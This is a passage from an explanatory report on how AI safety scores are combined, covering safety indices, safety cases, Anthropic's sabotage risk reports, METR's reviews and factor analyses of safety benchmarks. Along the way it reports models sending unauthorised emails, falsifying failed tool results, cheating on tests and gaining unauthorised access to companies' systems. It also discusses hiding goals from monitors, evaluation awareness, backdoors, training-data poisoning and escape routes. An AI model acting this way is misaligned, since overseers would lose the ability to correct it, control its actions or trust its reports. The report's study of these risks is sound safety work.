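| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

The falls range from 14.8 to 36.6 points across the 18 models. Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.1 have almost the same average, but someone who can rephrase a request several times will have much more success with Llama. The worst case is therefore the better guide to deliberate misuse, while the average is more relevant to people who ask once and accept the answer.

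Part of the fall is arithmetic. If a model refused 90% of harmful requests under each of five conditions, and its refusals were independent across conditions, it would average 90 but refuse all five versions of only 59% of requests (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Adding more conditions would lower the worst-case score further even if the model stayed the same, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if the testers tried equally hard to find failures.

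Switching rules changes the models' grades much more than their order. The largest move among the 18 models is Llama 3.1's fall from 11th to 13th. The choice of rule therefore matters little to a buyer who only wants to know which model did better, but it can change whether a model meets a required minimum score.

The four risks count equally, which makes it easy to overlook how much the weights of individual tests differ. In the detailed results, loss of control depends on a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. That benchmark determines a quarter of the overall score, while each of the eleven harmful manipulation tests determines about 2.3%. A deceptive model could pass the loss-of-control benchmark, the most heavily weighted test, by giving reassuring answers, which is the possibility that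 A's probe raised.

The manipulation results have a different weakness. In the blind audit, only half of the sampled rewordings in this category were judged to preserve the original harm. The audit sampled only eight pairs for each kind of change, but its result is still a reason to put less trust in this quarter of the score.

### Mixing capability into the score

Users of the dashboard can also make a model's capability count against it. If *s* is the safety score and *c* the model's capability on a scale from 0 to 100, the combined score is

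score(*w*) = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user chooses the weight *w*. At 0, only behaviour counts, and at 1, only lack of capability does.

The capability figures come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 47 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 36, both at their highest settings. Their worst-case safety scores are 65.35 and 30.79. If these figures apply to the versions that Emmerson's team tested, a weight of 0.5 gives

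GPT-5.6 Sol: √(65.35 × 53) ≈ 58.9

DeepSeek V4 Pro: √(30.79 × 64) ≈ 44.4

The gap shrinks from 34.6 points to 14.5. Because DeepSeek is the less capable model, it would overtake Sol at a weight above about 0.8.

The slider reflects the greater damage a capable model can do, but the formula doesn't calculate risk as severity times likelihood. Under that definition, a model that can do nothing poses no risk, however badly it behaves, and neither does a capable model that never misbehaves. With a weight of 0.5, the formula gives the incapable, badly behaved model a score of 0 and a perfectly behaved model as capable as Sol only 73. The combined score is therefore better read as a penalty for capability than as an estimate of risk. The scores in the published overview leave capability out.

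In the user study by Emmerson and colleagues, only 10 of 21 people said they understood what the score does not represent. The researchers also asked about the dashboard's settings and limits. Participants rated 13 statements on a five-point scale, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as agreement here.

| Statement | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I can tell evidence about a model from evidence about an organisation | 16 |
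| I understand how changing the capability weight affects the ranking | 16 |
| I understand how worst-case and average scoring can change the interpretation | 14 |
| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show an organisation is safe | 12 |

The team had built the dashboard to expose its assumptions, but nine of the 21 still didn't agree that it made the limits of a single score clear. People who see only a letter grade in a news story will probably understand those limits even less.

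### Refusals and useful answers

A model that refused every request would score extremely well on most of these benchmarks. Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). The index addresses this problem by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm. It uses four public evaluations and one of its own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

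For the Systemic Risk Index, Emmerson and colleagues tested whether models answer legitimate security questions, as they should, but left the results out of their grades. The companies' ranking on that test is almost the reverse of their overall ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The table combines the companies' scores on that test with their scores for cyberattacks, using weights chosen only for illustration.

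| | Cyberattack score | Legitimate questions | Equal weights | 70% on the cyberattack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 71.2 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| Anthropic | 73.3 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| OpenAI | 67.9 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 67.4 |
| Mistral | 10.2 | 98.8 | 54.5 | 36.8 |
| A model that refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |

Anthropic leads on the cyberattack score alone, but xAI leads under either combination. A weighted mean makes blanket refusal less attractive, but it can still be a good strategy if refusals carry enough weight. With 70% of the weight on refusals, a model that refuses everything beats both Anthropic and OpenAI.

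Whether usefulness belongs in a safety score depends on what the score is meant to measure. A hospital might reasonably count a model's refusal to explain a dangerous drug interaction as a safety failure. Someone worried only about bioweapons would see the same refusal as a nuisance, and might prefer to score usefulness separately.

Artificial Analysis deliberately keeps the index narrow, starting with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context. These exclusions should make the scores more consistent, since existing harm benchmarks agreed least on privacy. But a very manipulative model could still rank first.

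Industry partners helped to identify the harms of most concern. Artificial Analysis developed an accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and at least 24 other organisations supported it, including the security company CrowdStrike and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Such companies know what business customers worry about, but some also build or sell AI models and so have an interest in which harms an index counts. The published list includes the risks left for later, so readers can at least see what the index does not yet cover.

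The three indices also differ in what they treat as the model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services but runs open models locally without a separate safety filter. This is realistic for a determined attacker, who can leave the filter off. However, it means that a proprietary model's score describes a product while an open model's score describes the model alone, which could make the open model's score too low for a company that runs it behind a filter.

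### Nine companies, two rankings

The institute's index and the Systemic Risk Index cover the same nine companies. The dashboard scores here use the worst case. The third column gives the institute's grades for current harms, the domain closest to what the dashboard measures.

| Company | Institute's rank | Current harms | Dashboard rank | Dashboard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | B− | 1 | 73.5 |
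| OpenAI | 2 | C | 2 | 67.5 |
| Google | 3 | C | 5 | 50.9 |
| Meta | 4 | D− | 7 | 33.9 |
| Z.ai | 5 | C− | 4 | 59.3 |
| Alibaba | 6 | C− | 6 | 48.3 |
| xAI | 7 | F | 3 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | D− | 8 | 31.6 |
| Mistral | 9 | F | 9 | 17.9 |

If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* the number of companies, the rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 30)/720 = 0.75

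That apparent agreement comes entirely from the two companies at the top and the two at the bottom. Among the five in the middle, the correlation is −0.5. Five companies are too few to conclude that the indices really disagree there, but a buyer choosing between Google, Meta and xAI would get no consistent advice from them.

xAI's third place is narrow. It leads Z.ai by 0.3 points in the worst case, and if the models' average scores are used instead, Z.ai moves ahead by about two points. xAI would still be fourth, well above its seventh place in the other index.

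### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had the same problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six such ratings of 924 companies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71. The two AI indices correlate at 0.70 on the same measure, which uses scores instead of ranks, but with only nine companies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93.

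The study distinguishes three reasons why ratings disagree. Ratings differ in scope if one includes lobbying and another leaves it out. They differ in measurement if both include labour practices, but one uses staff turnover and the other uses court cases. They differ in weight if both measure the same things in the same way but give them different importance.

To find out how much each reason contributes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. These estimates explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings, so the researchers could separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The agencies' scores correlated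 at just 0.59 even on whether a company's chief executive also chairs the board, which anyone can look up.

Nobody has published such a breakdown for AI safety indices, and nine companies would be too few for a reliable one, but some of the disagreement can still be traced by hand. The two indices put 7 of the 36 pairs of companies in opposite orders. For three of those pairs, changing the weights of the domains or categories can't produce agreement. For example, xAI scores higher than Meta on all four of the dashboard's risks, while Meta's grades are at least as high as xAI's in all six of the institute's domains. The same is true of xAI and Google, and of Z.ai and Google.

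Meta's ranks differ mostly because the institute's index and the dashboard differ in scope. On current harms, the institute's index places Meta in a tie for sixth, close to its seventh place on the dashboard. Meta's fourth place overall comes from the institute's other domains, including a C− for its safety framework, which the dashboard doesn't consider. The choice of models may also have hurt Meta on the dashboard, where its two entries are Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024.

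xAI's case is different, because it ties for last place on current harms. The institute's reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to undress photographs of others, including minors. The dashboard records how models respond to test requests about weapons, hacking, power and persuasion, so these incidents could not affect it. Without xAI, the rank correlation between the institute's current harms grades and the dashboard's scores rises from 0.64 to 0.93. Dropping the most awkward case will always improve a correlation, but this is a large improvement from removing one company.

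This difference can count as scope or measurement, depending on how broadly one defines the categories. If "misuse of the model" is one category, incident reports and test questions are two ways of measuring it, but if sexual images are a separate category, the dashboard leaves them out. Berg and colleagues face the same difficulty and note that all of the disagreement would have counted as scope if they had matched only identical indicators. They repeated the analysis with a different set of categories and got consistent results, which makes their split between scope and measurement more credible.

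Even in an equally weighted average, one component with widely spread scores can decide which of two models ranks higher. This happens in an earlier index from EuroSafeAI, the group behind the Systemic Risk Index. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* averages four dimensions equally and gives Llama 4 Maverick 78 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Pro 61. On one dimension, Llama scores 92 and Gemini 2. Without that dimension, Gemini would lead by 80 to 73.

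Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. It explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The institute's panel could be prone to this, since an expert who generally trusts a company may grade it more kindly in every domain. Anthropic leads or ties for the lead in all six domains, which might be a rater effect or might mean that it does better. Reviewers' individual grades could help settle this, but they are confidential.

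The dashboard has a similar problem. When a benchmark has no fixed answer key, the dashboard uses one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI as judges, and these two companies rank highest. The comparison with human graders covered only 96 responses, too few to detect a modest bias towards models from the judges' own families.

These results suggest that using the same weights would do little to make AI safety indices agree. Berg and colleagues recommend shared disclosure rules and a shared list of categories, so that readers can see where ratings differ. In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because this would entrench an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They also found that the ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement.

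Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 99%. Berg and colleagues attribute the contrast with ESG ratings partly to a century of converging accounting standards and partly to the clear definition of creditworthiness as the probability that a borrower will default. AI safety indices don't yet have shared standards or a clear definition of what they measure, and agreeing on what to measure would probably improve them more than adjusting the weights again.

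## Reaching an overall verdict by argument

An assessor can also reach an overall verdict by setting out an argument for it instead of adding up scores. Engineers have long written such arguments, called safety cases, for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and some AI companies now assess their models in much the same way.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim about a particular use, for example that a bank can let a model move money without supervision. The author divides this claim into subclaims until each is narrow enough for a test result or a document to support it. The author must also explain why each piece of evidence supports its subclaim. A clean record in 300 trials is evidence about the bank's own payments only if the trials resembled them. The author writes down this assumption, which an index usually leaves unstated, so that a reviewer can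 challenge it.

The three kinds of evidence don't need a common unit here, because each can support a different subclaim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from January 2026, offers a taxonomy that places mechanistic, empirical and organisational evidence in one structure. In the invented example, a short case for using A's model at the bank might have three subclaims:

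| Subclaim (invented case) | Evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely misdirects money by mistake | No harmful actions in 300 trials, so an upper bound of 1.0% | A reason to think the trials resemble the bank's payments, and a lower bound |
| The model has no hidden harmful objective | The clean record supports this, but the probe's alarm counts against it | An explanation of the alarm |
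| Someone would catch a bad payment in time | Nine of ten governance practices met | A measured detection rate |

This case fails, mainly because nobody has explained the alarm. Meeting the tenth governance practice would not repair it, since the practices support a different subclaim. Unlike an average, which lets any component offset any other, a safety case lets a strength make up for a weakness only if its author can defend the trade-off. For example, if the bank delayed every payment by a day, and trials showed that its staff caught nearly all planted thefts, it could drop the subclaim about hidden objectives and rely on detection.

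A safety case can also persuade people of something false, since its author usually wants the conclusion to be true. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed serious hazards.

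### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

The part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers sabotage is structured like a safety case. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The main worry is a model that secretly pursues a dangerous goal across many situations. Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is not such a model, and that the company's safeguards would contain most of what the model might do anyway.

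The argument starts with what Anthropic expected before it tested the model. Opus 4.5, the previous version, had been widely used without showing signs of a dangerous goal, and Anthropic considered the new model similar in training and ability. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to rate the company's reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models practise for rewards, from 0 to 100 for how strongly they might encourage power-seeking. No rated environment scored above 18. When researchers had deliberately tried to produce misaligned models through small changes to normal training, they mostly got erratic misbehaviour rather than a consistent hidden goal. Anthropic concedes that this reasoning works only for a model that closely resembles its predecessor.

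The alignment tests then found no dangerous goal, but Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission to get a task done, and sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributes these faults to an excessive drive to finish the assigned task.

Such tests are of little use if the model can fool them, so Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 would be bad at hiding a goal. The model still made careless errors, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident. When researchers told it to carry out a secret side task while a monitor read its reasoning, it succeeded only 18% of the time. An automated audit also had a fairly good record, having identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers instructed an older model to show. However, one of the three it missed was a subtle form of deliberately poor research, which is among the dangers the report assesses.

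Interpretability supports this part of the case, but mainly as evidence against goals that are active in many contexts. Researchers also used steering to reduce evaluation awareness, and ran most of the important tests with and without steering.

The safeguards come last. An automated monitor checked at least 10% of most employees' prompts to the company's coding tool, and a person had to review code before it entered a shared codebase. Anthropic had no comparable monitoring for sabotage by models that outside customers were using, and it had not tested its monitors from end to end.

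Anthropic then rated how much each factor reduces the risk from each of eight routes to catastrophe. It describes prior expectations, alignment findings, capability findings and safeguards as "load-bearing" for most routes, meaning that a substantial change in any one could substantially raise the risk. Interpretability is included only as part of the alignment findings. Anthropic got from these ratings to its verdict of "very low but not negligible" by judgement, not by a formula.

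The four supports are also less independent than they seem. The clean tests, the monitoring and the good record of Opus 4.5 are reassuring mainly because Anthropic believes its models are not capable enough to hide a dangerous goal. If that belief were wrong, all three would be weaker evidence.

### Where METR disagreed

The evaluation group METR reviewed a standalone version of this argument, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which is nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February document. The reviewers saw the unredacted text and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR agrees with the verdict in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) but finds several of the subclaims weak. The reviewers were "uncertain" about a subclaim that much of the argument depends on, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

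The table sets Anthropic's ratings beside METR's opinion of the reasoning.

| Route to catastrophe | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring and related safeguards | METR on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread poor work on safety research | Strong | Weak | Significant issues |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
| Backdoors in code for later models | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
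| Poisoning later models' training data | Strong | Moderate | Significant issues |
| Escaping and operating alone | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
| Running undetected inside Anthropic | Moderate | Weak | Sufficient |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate | Sufficient |
| Sabotage of government decisions | Strong | Weak | Significant issues |

METR found significant issues in exactly the three routes where Anthropic relied most on the model being unlikely to try. Anthropic based that judgement on the alignment assessment, which METR didn't think was sensitive enough. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios, and knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own tests, for instance, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both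 models.

METR also objected to the evidence about what the model could do. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

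In another case, Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with secret side tasks had methodological problems and that the model's true success rate was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more suspicious that the other experiments had undiscovered problems. This kind of reasoning has no obvious place in an index, where correcting the score would only have improved it.

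METR agreed with the verdict, but would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That evidence was not part of Anthropic's argument. It is decent evidence that the model doesn't misbehave openly, but much weaker evidence that it isn't hiding misalignment, and Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle avoid notice for many months. Evidence from public use also arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model, so METR's agreement doesn't establish that the argument was good enough on the day of release.

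The review was not fully independent either, because Anthropic could veto its publication. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, but reports that this did not affect its major conclusions. The exchange also improved the argument, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its report. METR (2026) recommends that readers start with its review of the earlier draft, which shows the problems it originally found.

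METR still saw a significant omission in Anthropic's case and wanted Anthropic to state that the case depends on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The reviewers more firmly rejected the reasoning in a different part of the February document, about AI automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its rating of "very low".

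### The formal model of August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. It replaces the four claims with eight and connects them through a formula for expected catastrophic harm. *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains the formula step by step. In simplified notation, the total is

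*R* = *R*(eight routes) + *R*(other routes) + *R*(engineered)

The last term covers misalignment that a person or an AI creates on purpose, for instance by planting data in the training set. The other two cover misalignment that arises by itself. Anthropic splits the harm from the eight routes further:

*R*(eight routes) = Σₖ *Pₖ* · *Hₖ* · *Uₖ*

Here *P* is the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The sum runs over three kinds, *k*. Known misalignment is the sort that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means that its triggers are narrow enough for tests to miss. *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model* (2026) matches Anthropic's claims to the factors roughly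 as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No level given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

The formula is true by definition, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), so everything depends on the levels. Invented numbers show how they combine. Let a full catastrophe count as 1, "high" as 1, "somewhat low" as 0.3, "low" as 0.1 and "very low" as 0.01, and let the harm without a level be 1. The eight routes then contribute

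1 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.023

This is much closer to "very low" than to "low". Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's claims also pointed to "very low" for the eight routes, and that the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic traces this uncertainty to the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

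It may seem odd that uncertainty should raise a risk level when it could cut either way. But when an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, there is much more room for the truth to be worse than for it to be better. Suppose the invented total is 0.023 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 0.30 if it is not. With a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, the expected harm is

0.95 × 0.023 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.037

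With a 20% chance it is about 0.078. The risk more than doubles, although none of the factors in the formula has changed.

A single flaw in the argument could affect many factors at once. Its central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest of the argument depends on treating a lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that little occurs. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

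Mowshowitz objects more specifically to the estimate for pervasive misalignment. Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent the resulting catastrophic harm. But if such misalignment were present and still unknown, the company's tests and monitors would already have failed to detect it, which is a reason to expect them to fail again. *U* could therefore be far higher than usual.

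Mowshowitz also argues, from the formula alone, that the total could never have been "very low" on a consistent scale, with or without the incidents. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and a sum can't be smaller than its largest part.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined this argument for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Another METR team, which reviewed the section on automated research, had much more access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A single overall level would have hidden that disagreement. On Model 2, Anthropic admitted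 to being less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026).

### Verbal levels and probabilities

Anthropic's published wording has changed as follows:

| Date | Risk of catastrophe from misaligned models |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "very low but not negligible" |
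| April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "low" |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the October wording. In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but still called it "very low", so the term must cover a range. Nobody outside the company can tell how wide that range is, or whether the August increase to "low" was larger than the April increase.

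The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, ties its words to numbers. Its 2010 guidance for authors sets this scale:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

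Anthropic could not adopt these terms unchanged. A 5% chance of catastrophe would count as "very unlikely", and the lowest term covers both a one in 150 risk and a one in a million risk. A scale for catastrophes would need several more levels at the bottom.

The IPCC's other scale may be more useful. It rates confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. With two scales, Anthropic could have kept its risk estimate unchanged in August and reported lower confidence in it. In the February report, Anthropic had already come close to this for one threat, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which it rated as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

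Readers can misunderstand a term even when it has been defined. David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on people in 24 countries in 2014 and found that readers typically took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word helped.

The case against numbers is that Anthropic has no data to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, so a figure such as 0.4% would look more exact than it is. A broad range would avoid most of that problem. Attaching numbers to the evidence, for which data do exist, would also help. METR criticised Anthropic for never specifying, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goal. Without such a limit, the company can explain each new fault as overeagerness and leave the verdict unchanged.

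### Calculating confidence in an argument

Some safety engineers want to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. One approach treats the argument as a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims beneath it. Suppose a conclusion needs ten subclaims and each has a 95% probability. If they are independent, the probability that all ten hold is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

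The probability that all ten hold is 95% if they can only hold or fail together, and 50% if no two can fail together. The network can represent any of these relationships, but someone has to specify which one applies. Assuming independence would clearly be wrong for Anthropic's February argument, in which one belief about hiding supports several others.

Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence, lets an assessor assign some of the total weight to "unknown". For the claim that one of developer B's ten practices, picked at random, is in place, the assessor would assign 0.5 to true, 0.1 to false and 0.4 to unknown. In this theory, 0.5 is the belief in the claim and 0.9 is its plausibility, which is what the belief would be if every unknown practice turned out to be in place. These match B's lower and upper governance scores. A Bayesian would have to choose a single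 probability between them.

The theory's standard rule for combining independent sources multiplies their figures, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It can give absurd results when sources conflict. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that deception set off the probe on A's model, another is 99% sure that harmless role-play did, and each gives the remaining 1% to a faulty probe. A faulty probe is the only explanation they share, so the rule gives it

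(0.01 × 0.01) / (1 − 0.9999) = 1

Both experts thought this explanation very unlikely, yet the calculation makes it certain. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described the same problem in 1979, using the example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis.

In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments, most of which used Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. Supporters had usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than an experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway altered these examples and showed that the techniques could also produce implausible answers. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

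An invented case shows how a calculation can go wrong. An aircraft has ten hazards. Its builder is 95% confident of having controlled each of the first nine but has no evidence about the tenth. Averaging the ten figures, with the tenth counted as 0, gives 85.5%, which looks respectable although the tenth hazard could bring the aircraft down. The nine high figures compensate for the missing evidence, the same problem the argument was supposed to avoid.

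Supporters can reply that averaging is the wrong rule for hazards that must all be under control. Rui Wang, Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues have since developed Dempster–Shafer methods that use different rules for subclaims that are all necessary and for subclaims that support each other. These methods handle the aircraft example, but an assessor still has to choose the right rule and supply the starting figures.

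Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on a method called Assurance 2.0, want reviewers to check that the argument is logically sound and has no unanswered objections before they estimate probabilities. The estimates are mainly for finding where doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest adding up the doubts about the subclaims, which gives a cautious bound without assuming the subclaims are independent. For the ten subclaims above, the doubts add up to 50%, so the conclusion is at least 50% probable.

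*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, applied Assurance 2.0 in 2025 to an argument that an AI model could not give much help with cyberattacks. The researchers found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. Improving arguments seems the best use of such calculations at present. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples are a serious objection to approving a system because its confidence figure passes 95%, but a much weaker one to using rough figures to decide which subclaim to investigate next. In A's case, the bank can decide that without a calculation, because the unexplained alarm contradicts a subclaim that the whole case depends on.

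## Testing whether the combined number tracks safety

Two developers are too few to show whether probes, tests and governance scores usually agree. With an index that covers many models, researchers can check how strongly its indicators correlate, which suggests whether they measure one property or several. They can also check whether the models with poor scores later did more harm.

### Looking for a general safety factor

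Factor analysis explains the correlations among many tests by a few hidden properties, called factors. If one factor accounts for the correlations among all the tests, and each test correlates with it at 0.8, then any two tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the factor explains 64% of the variance in the scores. If refusal tests and honesty tests each correlate only with tests of their own kind, the scores will fit two factors well but not one. An average of all the tests would then hide whether a model was bad at refusing or at telling the truth.

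Principal component analysis is a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If *p* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, this first component accounts for

(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*

of the total variance. Even random numbers have a first component, so researchers compare its share with what random data of the same size would give.

The strongest evidence for a single factor comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including flattery, privacy protection and long-running sabotage. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and the first component explained 60.2% of the variance, about eight times as much as the second. In random data, the first component would rarely explain more than 14%. Self-preservation was the one exception to the pattern,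 with a slightly negative correlation with the general factor (−0.11), so a model's overall score is almost no help in predicting whether it would resist being shut down.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used more models and fewer tests, and got a different answer. For each of eight safety benchmarks they estimated every model's ability *θ* from

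*P*(safe answer) = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where *b* is the difficulty of a question, *a* is how sharply it separates good models from bad ones, and *σ* converts the result into a probability. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit poorly. Three factors explained 77% and fit well.

The first factor is called refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). The third, contextual harm, correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65. An average of all eight benchmarks would go up if a model simply refused more, because most of them test refusal.

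Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also found shared structure, but much less of it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average rank correlation was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce.

| | Petrova and Burden | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
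|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 24, from nine developers | 134, from many developers | OpenAI models only |
| Tests | 37 behaviours, many tested over several turns | Eight published benchmarks, mostly about refusal | Public and internal tests of many kinds |
| Scoring | One main AI judge | Each benchmark's own method | Varies by test |
| Variance explained by one dimension | 60.2% | 47% | 28.2% |
| Researchers' reading | One general factor | Three abilities | Some shared structure |

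The percentages aren't strictly comparable. The share of variance that a first component explains depends partly on the number of tests, and factor analysis counts only the variance that tests have in common, while principal component analysis counts all of it.

### Why the three results differ

Scoring probably explains part of the gap. Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge for all 37 behaviours. Suppose the behaviours were unrelated, but half the variance in every score came from how favourably the judge rated a model's general style. The scores for any two behaviours would then correlate at 0.5, and the first component would explain 51% of the variance even without any general alignment.

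There is some evidence that AI judges have this effect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, pairs that both used an AI judge tended to rank models similarly. Whether both used an AI judge predicted agreement better than whether both were meant to measure the same thing. This fits the large scorer effects in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. However, Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.84 between their judge's scores and people's on 50 scenarios, so the scores can't be mostly quirks of one judge unless people share those quirks. People and the judge did often disagree about why an answer was bad.

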